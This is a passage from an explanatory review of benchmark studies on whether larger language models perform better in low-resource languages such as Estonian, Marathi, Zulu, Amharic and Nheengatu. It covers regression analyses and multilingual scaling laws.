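The gain was very uneven. The EstLLM version scored 81.1% on grammatical cases, up from 9.9%, and 58.6% on trivia, up from 38.5%. But its score on school exams rose only from 54.2% to 57.5%, while the standard Llama 3.1 70B scored 76.0%. Estonian training taught the model how to write the language and a good deal about the country, but very little chemistry or biology. The small model is a reasonable choice for writing good Estonian prose, but using it to answer technical questions calls for more caution.

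OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored lower than its size would suggest, with an average of 37.2. Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, scored 48.8, and EuroLLM, a 9-billion-parameter model built for European languages, scored 40.9. Leaving out EstLLM and EuroLLM, the two models designed with languages like Estonian in mind, raises the rank correlation between size and score from 0.70 to 0.87. Size therefore predicts scores better among general-purpose models than in a group that includes models built for the language.

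Lillepalu and Alumäe also asked people to compare answers to 57 open-ended questions without knowing which models had written them. Among the eight open-weight models compared, the rank correlation between size and the share of comparisons won was 0.71, just short of significance at the 5% level. The judges preferred Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.1 405B, and Gemma 2 27B to both Llama models.

### African languages

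*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023; since expanded) combines 22 datasets covering 15 tasks and 64 African languages. The tasks include translation, summarization, school-level knowledge and mathematics. The paper tests ten open-weight models and two closed ones, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose developers don't publish parameter counts.

Across the ten open-weight models, size and average score have a rank correlation of 0.83 (95% interval about 0.41 to 0.96). Much of this correlation, which appears as strong as the Japanese one, comes from the gap between six weak models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and four stronger, larger ones. Within the stronger group, size explains little. Gemma 2 27B has the highest average, 47.7, ahead of Llama 3.1 70B with 43.3. Gemma 2 9B scores 42.9, only 0.4 points below Llama 3.1 70B, with 61 billion fewer parameters.

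A smaller version of the benchmark, with seven tasks and 14 African languages, includes English scores on the same tasks:

| Model | English average | African-language average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 80.6 | 43.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.0 | 39.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0 | 39.6 |
| Aya-101 13B | 61.8 | 42.2 |

Llama 3.1 70B is ten points better than Gemma 2 9B in English but almost level with it in the African languages. Aya-101, which Cohere's research lab trained on about 100 languages, is 18 points worse than Llama in English but slightly better in the African languages. English scores are therefore a poor guide to how these models compare in the African languages.

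But Aya-101 scored lower than Llama 3.1 70B on school-level knowledge questions in African languages (30.3% compared with 40.6%) and on mathematics (4.9% compared with 26.5%). As in Estonian, a smaller model with more exposure to the languages did better at understanding text than at answering questions that require outside knowledge.

Ojo and colleagues found that scores rise with the amount of text available online in each language. Among the African languages, Swahili, with more than 2.4 gigabytes, scored highest, and Wolof, with 5 megabytes, scored lowest. Lelapa AI, a South African company that builds small language models, helped develop AfroBench. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Understand Your Home Language?* (Shikwambane, 2026), the company uses these findings to argue that more parameters and more data don't guarantee good results in every language. The scores support that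 claim, but they don't show that small models are generally better.

AfroBench's main results are old. The project page, McGill NLP's *How Good are Large Language Models on African Languages?*, still ranks GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro highest. Ojo and colleagues later tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and Lugha-Llama, a model adapted to African languages, on the smaller version of the benchmark. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so AfroBench is better evidence of how size relates to performance than of how well current models handle African languages.

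An average over many languages can also hide large differences between them. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (Ogunade, 2026) compared three models on AfriXNLI, a natural language inference test in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Ogunade excluded English, French and Swahili because of contamination, which left 15 African languages with 600 examples each.

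The three models are classifiers with 118, 278 and 560 million parameters, far smaller than the chat models in the other studies. The smallest scored 41.0%, the middle one 54.5% and the largest 52.3%. Although the middle and largest models were only 2.2 points apart overall, they differed by more than ten points in six of the 15 languages. The largest scored 14.5 points higher in Amharic and 12.7 points higher in Oromo, while the middle one scored 22.0 points higher in Igbo and 20.0 points higher in Shona. The largest model scored higher in eight languages and the middle one in seven.

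Ogunade also shows how easy it is to overstate the evidence from a multilingual test. If the 9,000 examples are treated as independent, the middle model's lead of 2.2 points has a 95% interval from 0.9 to 3.5, which looks significant. But examples in the same language tend to favor the same model, so having thousands of them doesn't make up for having only 15 languages. When Ogunade accounted for this by resampling whole languages as well as examples, the interval widened to between −3.5 and 8.3 points, which includes zero.

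The result shows that a customer who needs Igbo and one who needs Amharic should choose different models, although choosing by parameter count would lead both to the same one. It doesn't show that doubling a model's size has no effect, because the middle model, a version of Microsoft's mDeBERTa, and the largest, a version of Facebook's XLM-RoBERTa, also differ in design and training.

### Medicine in nine languages

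*HealMed* (2026) comes closest to combining specialist work with low-resource languages. It contains the same 1,000 medical examples in English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Swahili and Zulu. Medical experts checked every translation, which matters because translation errors can change the scores. *HealMed* tested 14 models on multiple-choice questions and natural language inference. Five were closed models, six were configurations of general open-weight models, and three were models with extra medical training.

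For each model, the team compared average accuracy in the six higher-resource languages with that in the three lower-resource ones, Thai, Swahili and Zulu. The five closed models scored only 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points lower in the lower-resource group, where their accuracy ranged from 79.0% to 84.0%. None of the other models exceeded 60.0% in that group.

Two of the open-weight models show why an overall score can mislead. Qwen2.5-72B averaged 65.0% over the nine languages and Gemma 3 27B averaged 65.3%, but the gap between the two language groups was 26.8 points for Qwen and only 9.7 for Gemma. Working back from these figures gives the averages for each group:

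| Model | Six higher-resource languages (%) | Thai, Swahili and Zulu (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 73.9 | 47.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.5 | 58.8 |

The larger model is about five points better in the higher-resource languages and almost 12 points worse in the others. A hospital in Durban that relied on results from Europe and East Asia would pick the wrong model.

Medical training didn't prevent losses in the lower-resource group, where the three medical models dropped by 13.6 to 20.8 points, more than the general-purpose Gemma 3 27B did. They did better on medical questions than their size would suggest only in languages they handled well.

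Results also vary widely among languages classed as "lower-resource". On average, models scored 5.9 points lower in Thai than in English, about the same drop as in Japanese and Chinese, but 15.4 points lower in Swahili and 28.9 lower in Zulu. The gap between models at the 25th and 75th percentiles also grew, from 8.5 points in English to 24.9 in Swahili and 44.4 in Zulu. The choice of model therefore matters far more in Zulu than in English, though most buyers would look at English scores for evidence.

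Ten of the models also wrote free-form answers, which another language model scored from 1 to 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 4.31 in the higher-resource languages and 4.35 in the lower-resource ones, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 3.93 in both. The other eight models all did worse in the lower-resource languages, with Qwen2.5-72B falling by 1.35 points. Many of the problems were with language. Of the Zulu answers, 64.2% had errors in medical terminology, and 30.9% were partly or wholly in the wrong language.

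The closed models' sizes are not public, so we can't tell whether they hold up because they are larger. They may also have had more Swahili and Zulu in their training data. Among the models of known size, Qwen3 32B in reasoning mode did best overall. It beat DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, although it too lost 21.7 points in the lower-resource languages.

### What these comparisons can't separate

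Among models from different developers, newer ones are often larger, and companies that can afford to train very large models can usually also afford better data and more post-training. A correlation between size and scores may therefore partly reflect these other advantages.

Release date can matter more than size. In AfroBench, Google's Gemma 1.1 7B averaged 29.1 and its successor, Gemma 2 9B, averaged 42.9, a gain of 13.8 points with only 2 billion more parameters. Tripling the size from Gemma 2 9B to Gemma 2 27B added only 4.8 points. Comparing Gemma 1.1 7B directly with Gemma 2 27B would therefore overstate the effect of size, because most of the gain came from a better generation of models.

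The developer matters as well. On the Estonian benchmark, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B averaged 40.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2 72B, which is nearly the same size, averaged 28.0. The two companies may have used different amounts of Estonian text, different tokenizers or different post-training. The scores alone aren't enough to determine which of these caused the gap.

Post-training can change results even more. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 236 open-ended questions about linguistics and literature. The questions are all in English, so the results are not evidence about low-resource languages. However, the models include three versions of DeepSeek with 671 billion parameters each. On the questions used for the main comparisons, human judges gave the base model 2.7%, the instruction-tuned V3 40.5% and the reasoning model R1 49.1%. These scores span almost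 the full range among the open-weight models, the best of which was Gemma 4 31B with 51.1%.

On the same benchmark, the correlation between parameter count and average score depends on which models are included. Over all 17 models, using estimated sizes for the three closed ones, there was a statistically significant Pearson correlation of 0.56. Over the 14 models with disclosed sizes, there was no significant correlation. Neither result is very reliable, because the first relies on guesses about the sizes of the three highest-scoring models, and the second includes two base models that could barely answer the questions, one of which ties for the largest in the set.

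Foster and colleagues emphasize that size had no significant association with the number of "partial-credit" answers. That number is a poor measure of quality, because a better model may turn some wrong answers into partly correct ones and some partly correct answers into fully correct ones, leaving the number of partly correct answers unchanged. Across all 17 models, the number of fully correct answers did rise with size (rank correlation 0.67), although this again depends on the estimated sizes.

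The way researchers run the models can also distort the apparent effect of size. Lillepalu and Alumäe ran the small models on their own server but used outside companies to run the medium and large ones. The quality of the large models' answers varied dramatically between companies, so they blocked seven companies. Any remaining problems would affect only the medium and large models and make size look less useful than it is.

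Statistical adjustment could in principle separate these factors, but it would need many more models. The 19 open-weight models in the Estonian study come from nine developers, six of which contributed only one model each. With only one model from a developer, there is no way to tell how much of its score is due to size and how much to the developer. That leaves 13 models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, spread over several generations, for estimating the effect of size.

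## The same model family at several sizes

Comparing models within one family avoids most of the differences between developers. Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 72B have the same tokenizer and design and much the same training text, so if the 72B model answers more questions correctly, its size is the most likely reason.

Comparing models from the same family is the fairest test of size short of training new models, though not a perfect one. Developers sometimes train a family's small models on the output of its large ones, and some families mix dense and mixture-of-experts models, as with the two Qwen3 models in Ovcharov's Ukrainian study. These comparisons show a strong and consistent benefit from size in languages with a reasonable amount of text on the web. The benefit is much less reliable in languages with very little text, including for legal translation.

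### School arithmetic in 15 languages

The most thorough same-family study is *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026). It uses 100 templates for school arithmetic problems, with blanks for names and numbers. Native speakers translated the templates with the help of language models and adapted the currencies and units. The team generated 20 versions of each problem in each of 15 languages, or 30,000 questions in total.

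Changing the numbers limits the effect of contamination. Models scored 3.1 percentage points lower on the new versions than on the original problems. Correct answers in arithmetic are also the same in every language, whereas correct medical advice can differ between countries.

The team tested 35 dense models from nine families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 11 of the models both with and without reasoning mode, giving 46 sets of results. The Qwen2.5 family covers the widest range of sizes:

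| Qwen2.5 model | English (%) | Marathi (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.0 | 1.5 | 54.5 |
| 3B | 81.5 | 14.1 | 67.4 |
| 7B | 92.1 | 31.9 | 60.2 |
| 14B | 95.0 | 62.4 | 32.6 |
| 32B | 97.4 | 72.0 | 25.4 |
| 72B | 97.5 | 80.2 | 17.3 |

Above 7 billion parameters, English scores barely improve, while the Marathi score more than doubles. Someone choosing a model from the English results alone would conclude that the 7B model was nearly as good as the 72B.

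The other families follow the same pattern. With reasoning mode off, the larger model averaged higher across the 15 languages in all 58 same-family pairs. In pairs from different families, the larger model scored higher in 340 of 451 (75%). When it was at most twice the size of the other model, it scored higher in only 73 of 122 (60%).

Models of similar size can score very differently. Among those with 7 to 9 billion parameters, averages ranged from 26.1% for OLMo 2 7B to 86.1% for Qwen3.5 9B. Qwen3 4B averaged 80.7%, compared with 56.1% for Apertus 70B.

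### The regression

To separate the influences on these scores, Enevoldsen and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression. It estimates the probability p that a particular model answers a particular question correctly:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁·size + β₂·resources + β₃·reasoning + β₄·distance + β₅·fertility + interactions + u(family) + u(model) + u(variant) + u(language) + u(template) + u(model × language)

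The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. It is 0 when p is 50%, positive above that and negative below. The β₀ term is a baseline, and the other β terms are the effects of measured features:

- Size is the logarithm of the parameter count.
- Resources is the logarithm of the number of pages in the language in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.
- Reasoning is 1 if reasoning mode is on and 0 if it is off.
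- Distance measures how much the language's grammar differs from English, using 103 features such as word order.
- Fertility is a model's number of tokens per word, relative to other models in the same language.
- Interactions let one effect depend on another. For example, language resources might matter less for large models.

The u terms, called random effects, account for differences that the measured features don't explain. The family term covers what models in a family share, such as training text. Without it, the seven Qwen2.5 models would count as seven independent pieces of evidence. The model term covers differences between models in the same family, and the variant term separates a model's runs with reasoning mode on from its runs with it off. The language and template terms allow some languages and problems to be harder than others. The model × language term allows a model to be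 unusually good or bad in a particular language.

For each type of random effect, the regression estimates a standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread around zero.

### What the coefficients mean

These are the main results:

| Feature | Coefficient (log-odds) | Change it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.77 | 3.6 times as many parameters |
| Language resources | 0.77 | 7.3 times as many web pages |
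| Reasoning mode | 0.67 | Off to on |
| Distance from English | −0.25 | One standard deviation further away |

Relative fertility had no clear effect. For size and resources, each change in the last column also equals one standard deviation across the models or languages tested.

Enevoldsen and colleagues report a size coefficient of 1.77 in the abstract but 1.88 in one passage of the results. The 1.77 comes from the full regression. The 1.88 matches a simpler regression without the reasoning terms, so it doesn't belong with the other coefficients in the table.

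The team also reports that each doubling of parameters adds 0.99 to the log-odds, which again matches the simpler version. To see what this means, take a model with a 50% chance of solving a problem. Its log-odds are 0, and a doubling raises them to 0.99:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.99)) = 0.73

An increase of 0.99 in log-odds raises the chance of success from 50% to about 73%. The full regression gives an increase of 0.95 per doubling, which raises it from 50% to 72%. The gain in percentage points depends on where the model starts. An increase of 0.99 takes a model from 10% to 23%, but from 90% to only 96%.

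Doubling the number of web pages in a language adds only about 0.25. On this estimate, doubling a model's size helps as much as having about 15 times as many web pages in the language.

Size has the largest coefficient partly because the team deliberately chose model families with a wide range of sizes. One standard deviation is therefore a big step, such as from 7 billion parameters to 25 billion. Moving from a 27B to a 32B model would bring far less benefit.

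### Does size close the gap between languages?

The interaction between size and resources was −0.27, which means larger models depend less on how much text a language has. An increase of one standard deviation in resources adds 1.04 to the log-odds for a model with about 2 billion parameters, but 0.51 for a model with 25 billion.

Some of this could be a ceiling effect. A model that scores 97% in English can hardly improve there, but its Marathi score can still rise. To check, Enevoldsen and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the 20 models that scored below 90% in English. The interaction shrank to −0.19, roughly 70% of the original estimate, but remained statistically significant.

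Increasing model size did not reduce the disadvantage of languages whose grammar is very different from that of English. The interaction between size and grammatical distance was close to zero in every version of the analysis. But grammatical distance from English is closely correlated with tokens per word (r = 0.8), so the grammar itself may not cause the disadvantage.

Reasoning mode helped too, especially in small models. Qwen3 4B averaged 87.6% with reasoning on, ahead of Qwen3 8B with it off (85.1%). Reasoning raised Qwen3 32B's average only from 90.9% to 93.1%.

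To find where in a solution the models went wrong, the team also checked whether each response contained the numbers from the question, the correct intermediate results and the correct final answer. The size coefficient was 0.49 for the numbers, 0.93 for the intermediate results and 1.88 for the final answer. Size therefore mattered much more for completing a calculation than for picking out the numbers. If the same holds for legal work, size may help less with listing the articles a court cites than with applying them to a new case.

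### A 32B model in Marathi

Enevoldsen and colleagues estimate that a 32B model performs in Marathi like a 10B model does in English, so a Marathi speaker needs a model about three times as large to get the same results as an English speaker.

The penalty looks larger within individual families. Qwen2.5 32B scored 72.0% in Marathi, between the English scores of the 1.5B and 3B models. Gemma 3 27B scored 86.7% in Marathi, about the same as Gemma 3 4B in English (87.1%). In these families, Marathi speakers need a model about seven to fifteen times larger than English speakers do for the same score.

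Some of the difference comes from formatting. The prompt told models to put the final answer in a special box, and an answer without the box counted as wrong even if it was correct. The models followed this instruction 94.5% of the time in German but only 77.1% in Marathi.

### Predicting a language and predicting a model

A result from Enevoldsen and colleagues explains much of the disagreement over whether size matters. They compared a regression that included size but no language features with one that also included resources, distance and fertility. Adding these features removed 92% of the unexplained variation between languages, but only 23% of the variation in how particular models fare in particular languages. Alternative versions of the analysis gave 89% to 91% and 16% to 20%, respectively.

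It is fairly easy to predict that models will generally do worse in Marathi than in German, but much harder to predict which models will do especially badly. OLMo 3.1 32B, from a series whose training text is about 90% English, scored 96.4% in English and 19.3% in Estonian. Gemma 3 4B, with an eighth as many parameters, scored 87.1% in English and at least 50.7% in all the other languages, including Estonian.

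The random effects show how large these differences are:

| Source of unexplained variation | Standard deviation (log-odds) |
|---|---|
| Model family | 1.31 |
| Problem template | 1.21 |
| Model within its family | 0.73 |
| Model-language combination | 0.58 |
| Language | 0.25 |
| Reasoning variant | 0.13 |

Doubling a model's parameters adds 0.95 on the same scale. Belonging to a family one standard deviation better than average therefore adds more than doubling the model's size.

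These figures also give a rough answer to a buyer's question. Suppose two models come from different families and one is twice the size of the other. The larger one has an expected advantage of 0.95 in a typical language with reasoning mode off. But family, model, variant and model-language differences apply to both models, so the actual gap varies around 0.95 with a standard deviation of

√(2 × (1.31² + 0.73² + 0.58² + 0.13²)) ≈ 2.3

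If the variation follows a normal distribution, as the regression assumes, the larger model has about a 66% chance of being better in that language. With ten times as many parameters, the chance rises to about 92%.

When two models belong to the same family, the family term cancels out. The larger model then has about a 76% chance of being better in the language if it has twice as many parameters, and about a 92% chance if it has four times as many. These estimates are rough because nine families are too few to measure the variation between families precisely, but they show how both sides of the dispute can be right. Size has a large effect on average, but a modest size advantage often doesn't outweigh the other differences between two products.

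### Forecasting scores in a new language

The team also tested whether the regression could predict scores in a new language by leaving out one language at a time, fitting the regression to the other 14, and predicting the missing scores. The typical error was 3.2 percentage points for the average over all models and 6.0 points for a particular model. Testing that model on ten templates in the new language reduced that model's error to 4.2 points.

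An error of 6 points is small for scores that range from nearly 0% to 98%, but the forecasts used each model's results in the other 14 languages as well as its size. Those results showed whether the model was better or worse than its size would suggest.

Some of the regression's predictions were far off. It predicted about 75% in English for Apertus 70B, which scored 23%, slightly below Apertus 8B. The 70B model averaged 58.5% in the other languages, so poor arithmetic is unlikely to be the main reason for its low English score. It may have failed to follow the answer format.

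These estimates may not apply to the work of a clinic or law firm, because school arithmetic requires almost no specialist knowledge and its errors are easy to define. The team left out mixture-of-experts models because their sizes are hard to compare with those of dense models. Four of the six models of known size in Ovcharov's original Ukrainian study are mixture-of-experts models, so the regression can't show whether total or active parameters matter there.

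### Medical questions

*Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 models on a much larger medical benchmark, with six sets of questions in 12 languages, including Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Gemma 3 4B averaged 37.7% and Gemma 3 27B averaged 58.8%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B averaged 67.4% and gpt-oss-120B averaged 74.7%. Both gpt-oss models use mixture-of-experts designs, so the benefit of size is not limited to dense models.

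Differences between families were again large. The 20B gpt-oss model beat the 27B Gemma by 8.5 points, and gpt-oss-120B slightly outscored the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning training also improved results at the same size, from 69.2% for DeepSeek-V3 to 74.6% for R1.

Eight of the 12 languages are high-resource, so a larger model's average could rise without any improvement in Wolof. Yang and colleagues found that nearly all the models did much worse in the four low-resource languages. The averages suggest that size helps with medical questions, but they don't show how much it helps when the questions are in a low-resource language such as Yoruba.

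### Proverbs in Arabic and Amharic

Larger models may need some minimum exposure to a language before their size helps. *ADAGE* (Haj Ahmed and Grissom, 2026) tested this indirectly with proverbs. A model read a short scenario and chose which of four proverbs fitted it, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The test lets us compare the same model families across languages with very different resources, though it doesn't involve specialist work.

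| Gemma 3 model | Arabic (%) | Amharic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 270M | 24.5 | 24.0 |
| 1B | 30.0 | 27.8 |
| 4B | 50.6 | 30.3 |
| 12B | 65.3 | 39.2 |
| 27B | 70.1 | 41.3 |

From 1B to 27B, the Arabic score rises by 40 points and the Amharic score by 13.5. Between 1.7B and 32B, Qwen3's Arabic score rises from 44.7% to 67.4%, while its Amharic score rises only from 29.6% to 30.7%.

Haj Ahmed and Grissom conclude that scaling brings negligible improvement in Amharic, and suggest that more parameters help only once a model has a minimum command of the language. The Qwen3 scores fit this well, but "negligible" understates the improvement in Gemma 3. The Amharic test has 716 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, and Gemma 3 27B is clearly better than both chance and the 4B model.

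The Amharic questions may also be flawed. A language model wrote the scenarios, and automatic quality checks flagged 37.6% of the Amharic test items. Removing those items changed the scores of the five best models by no more than 1.3 points, but the models that did the checking may be weak in Amharic too. Without scores from Amharic speakers, it is hard to know how much of the problem lies with the questions.

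This may not contradict the arithmetic study, in which size helped most in languages with fewer resources, because the languages in that study had a geometric mean of about 25 million pages each in Common Crawl. A larger model may make better use of a modest amount of text in a language but gain little where there is hardly any. Even in Marathi, Qwen2.5 improved by only about 13 points between 1.5B and 3B, then by 30 between 7B and 14B.

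### The Brazilian constitution in Nheengatu

A study of legal translation comes closest to combining specialist work, a very low-resource language and models from one family. The language is Nheengatu, which is Indigenous to the Amazon and has about 6,000 to 10,000 speakers. In 2023, Brazil's Supreme Court and National Council of Justice published a Nheengatu translation of the federal constitution that took 15 Indigenous translators two years.

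In *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu*, Carraro, Zevallos and colleagues (2026) trained translation models on this text, together with dictionary examples, school books and transcribed conversations. They started from the 600-million-parameter and 1.3-billion-parameter versions of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. NLLB-200 doesn't cover Nheengatu, so the team added it and trained both versions on about 13,000 pairs of Portuguese and Nheengatu passages. They kept whole articles of the constitution out of training for testing.

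They scored the translations with chrF++, which measures how many short sequences of letters and words a translation shares with a human one. A perfect match scores 100. Moving from the smaller to the larger model changed the scores as follows:

| Type of text | Into Nheengatu | Into Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | −0.3 | +1.3 |
| Conversation | No clear change | +2.5 |
| Dictionary-style sentences | +3.1 | +3.0 |

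When translating the constitution into Nheengatu, the 1.3B model scored 29.67, while three training runs of the 600M model scored between 29.89 and 30.12. More than doubling the parameter count did not improve translation on this task, although it improved translation from Nheengatu for every type of text.

The difference between directions makes sense because NLLB-200 had already been trained on a lot of Portuguese, and a larger model can learn to write it better. But to write legal Nheengatu, the model has to use translators' words for concepts such as "civil registry" and "death certificate", and there are few texts to learn them from.

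Carraro and colleagues argue that rarity alone doesn't explain the main difficulty with these terms. They examined 40 translations, 20 from each model, and found 90 places where an expected term was missing. The missing terms had appeared a median of ten times in the training data. But several had competing translations in the sources, and a larger model can't learn a term's standard translation if none exists. The largest modern Nheengatu dictionary had a usable entry for only one of 54 outstanding legal terms.

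Supplying a glossary improved the model's terminology more than increasing its size did. In the final test, supplying glossary terms with the text raised the share of expected terms in the 1.3B model's translations from 47.8% to 57.3%. In an earlier round of tests, the larger model used about the same share of expected terms as the smaller one. For a court or ministry, agreeing on terminology may be a better use of money than a bigger model.

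The evidence is limited because the team trained the 1.3B model only once, and another run might have scored somewhat higher or lower. Also, in the earlier round, the larger model scored slightly higher on constitutional text into Nheengatu, at 32.03 against the smaller model's average of 31.25, though this gain was much smaller than the 2.3 points in the other direction.

Spelling also affects the scores. Nheengatu has several writing traditions, and the constitution itself contains more than one spelling of some words. A correct translation can therefore lose points for using a different accent mark. The team describes unsettled terminology as an important cause of the plateau but doesn't claim it is the only one. It has not yet reported ratings from Nheengatu speakers.

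### Older models in 204 languages

Earlier evidence covers far more languages but much weaker models. *The Impact of Model Scaling on Seen and Unseen Language Performance* (Pokharel, Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from the XGLM, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families, ranging from about 0.56 to 7.5 billion parameters. BLOOMZ is BLOOM with extra training in following instructions.

The team tested the models in 204 languages or dialects on two tasks: sorting sentences into seven topics, such as health and politics, and translating sentences into English. They separated "seen" languages, which appear in the published list of a model's training languages, from "unseen" ones. Of the 204, 30 were seen languages for XGLM and 45 were for BLOOM and BLOOMZ.

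For each family, they fitted a straight line to its scores at different sizes. A steeper slope means that larger models did better by a wider margin. These are the slopes for sorting sentences by topic, where scores run from 0 to 1:

| Family | Seen, no examples | Seen, with examples | Unseen, no examples | Unseen, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.007 | −0.005 |
| BLOOM | 0.000 | 0.056 | −0.004 | 0.042 |
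| BLOOMZ | 0.025 | 0.072 | 0.013 | 0.050 |

Without examples in the prompt, size made little difference. With two examples per topic, larger models did clearly better in most cases. The exception was XGLM in unseen languages, where scores fell slightly as size increased. The same family can therefore appear to benefit a lot or hardly at all from size, depending on the prompt. Similarly, the two Qwen3 models swapped rank on Ukrainian court outcomes when Ovcharov added examples.

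In translation, only BLOOMZ improved clearly with size. But Pokharel and colleagues note that its developers had trained it on part of the same translation dataset. Larger models are generally better at memorising training text, so contamination may account for some of the improvement. XGLM and BLOOM did not have this advantage, and their translations improved little with size.

The amount of text in a language also predicted results better in some families than in others. When the models were given no examples, the correlation between topic scores and a language's share of the training data ranged from 0.41 to 0.68 for the BLOOM models, but was never above 0.18 for XGLM. A broader rating of each language's resources, from 0 to 5, correlated more strongly with BLOOM's scores at every size (0.64 to 0.80). Neither measure shows whether adding text in a language would have raised the scores,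 because none of these models came in versions that differed only in their training data.

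## Training experiments and the share of data in each language

Some researchers have trained hundreds of models, varying the size, the amount of text or the mix of languages, to find out how much the text in a language affects a model. They found that a larger model helps less as text in the language gets scarcer, and that text in other languages makes up for only part of the shortage. But most of the experiments measure how well a model predicts text, which is an imperfect guide to how well it answers medical questions.

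### What a scaling law predicts

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss, or prediction error, is the average of −ln(p) across tokens, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. The loss on a single token is 0.69 if p is 50% and 2.30 if p is 10%, so lower is better.

Researchers obtain a scaling law by fitting a formula for this loss to the results of many training runs with different model sizes and amounts of text. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early laws in 2020, using English text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised them in 2022 with the "Chinchilla" law, which implied that many large models had been trained on too little text for their size.

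### The ATLAS law for many languages

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, extended these laws to multilingual models. They carried out 774 training runs, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters and text in more than 400 languages, and measured the loss in 48 of them. For a model trained on K languages in equal amounts, they fitted this formula:

L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

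- L is the loss in one language, the target language.
- L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and text, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens in the target language.
- A and B are constants that set how much size and text matter.
- α and β determine how quickly the loss falls as size and text increase.
- φ and ψ determine how the number of languages changes the need for size and text.

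The second term is the capacity term, the part of the loss that a larger model can reduce. The third is the data term, which only more text can reduce. With one language, K is 1 and the formula becomes the Chinchilla law.

This formula is based on training runs with one language, two languages, and mixtures of 4 to 50. Longpre and colleagues found φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. Since φ is positive, the capacity term grows as languages are added, but the negative ψ means that the model needs slightly less text in each language when it also learns from others.

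Going from one language to 50, with N and D unchanged, raises the capacity term by 54% (a factor of 50^0.11) and lowers the data term by 14% (a factor of 50^(−0.04)). Sharing a model therefore tends to raise the loss for a language with plenty of text, since little of that loss comes from the data term, but may lower it for a language with little text.

The formula also shows how much larger a model must be to take on more languages. Suppose the number of languages grows from K to rK. To keep the capacity term the same, the new size N′ must satisfy

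A·(rK)^φ / N′^α = A·K^φ / N^α

Cancelling A and K^φ and rearranging gives

N′ / N = r^(φ/α)

The team's worked examples imply that α is about 0.45 and β about 0.15, so φ/α is about 0.24. Covering four times as many languages then requires a model 4^0.24, or about 1.4, times as large, and covering ten times as many requires one about 1.75 times as large. In a Google blog post also titled *ATLAS*, Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026) report that doubling the number of languages requires 1.18 times the parameters and 1.66 times the total text, which leaves each language with 83% as much text as before.

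These requirements are modest for a developer. But 83% of the original amount may still be more text than exists in a small language, and the formula doesn't account for a limited supply of text.

### When a larger model stops helping

As N grows, the capacity term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches

L∞ + B·K^ψ / D^β

Increasing model size cannot reduce the data term. If D is very small, that term makes up most of the avoidable loss, and a larger model can reduce only the small remainder.

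Longpre and colleagues also fitted separate laws for models trained on a single language, which can be used to quantify the two terms. The table is for a model with a billion parameters, trained for one pass over all the text available in the team's dataset. The last two columns show how much the loss falls when the model is made eight times larger and when the amount of text is doubled.

| Language | Available tokens | Capacity term | Data term | Gain from 8 times the size | Gain from twice the text |
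|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.8 trillion | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Hindi | 7.9 billion | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Swahili | 770 million | 0.28 | 1.21 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Increasing model size eightfold helps much more than doubling the text in English, but doubling the text helps more in Hindi and Swahili. Making the Swahili model infinitely large would reduce the loss by only 0.28 and leave the data term at 1.21.

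The numbers are approximate. The English row is calculated for far more text than these experiments used, and the Swahili law has an L∞ of zero, which would mean that a good enough model could predict Swahili perfectly. But the difference between English and the other two languages is large enough that it would remain even if the numbers were considerably off.

A developer can also train the model on the same text several times. ATLAS treats each repetition as less useful than the one before. If U is the amount of unique text and λ is the rate at which repetition loses its value, the useful amount of text cannot exceed U(1 + 1/λ), however long training continues. Longpre and colleagues saw these diminishing returns in both Hindi and Swahili.

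This could explain why Qwen3's score on Amharic proverbs hardly rose with size, and why the larger translation model was no better at translating the Brazilian constitution into Nheengatu. Neither study varied the amount of text, so they can't confirm this explanation.

### The share of text and the amount of text

Researchers call the drop in performance from fitting many languages into one model the "curse of multilinguality". The 54% increase in the capacity term is one estimate of it, but the effect doesn't always appear. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, trained 3-billion-parameter models on 25 to 400 languages, with English always making up 40 billion of the 100 billion tokens. When the other languages appeared in their natural proportions, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages.

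The two studies don't necessarily conflict. When languages keep their natural shares of the data, the 400th language has very little text and takes up little of the model's capacity, whereas ATLAS gave every language the same amount of text. When Foroutan and colleagues gave small languages more than their natural share, the English loss rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707.

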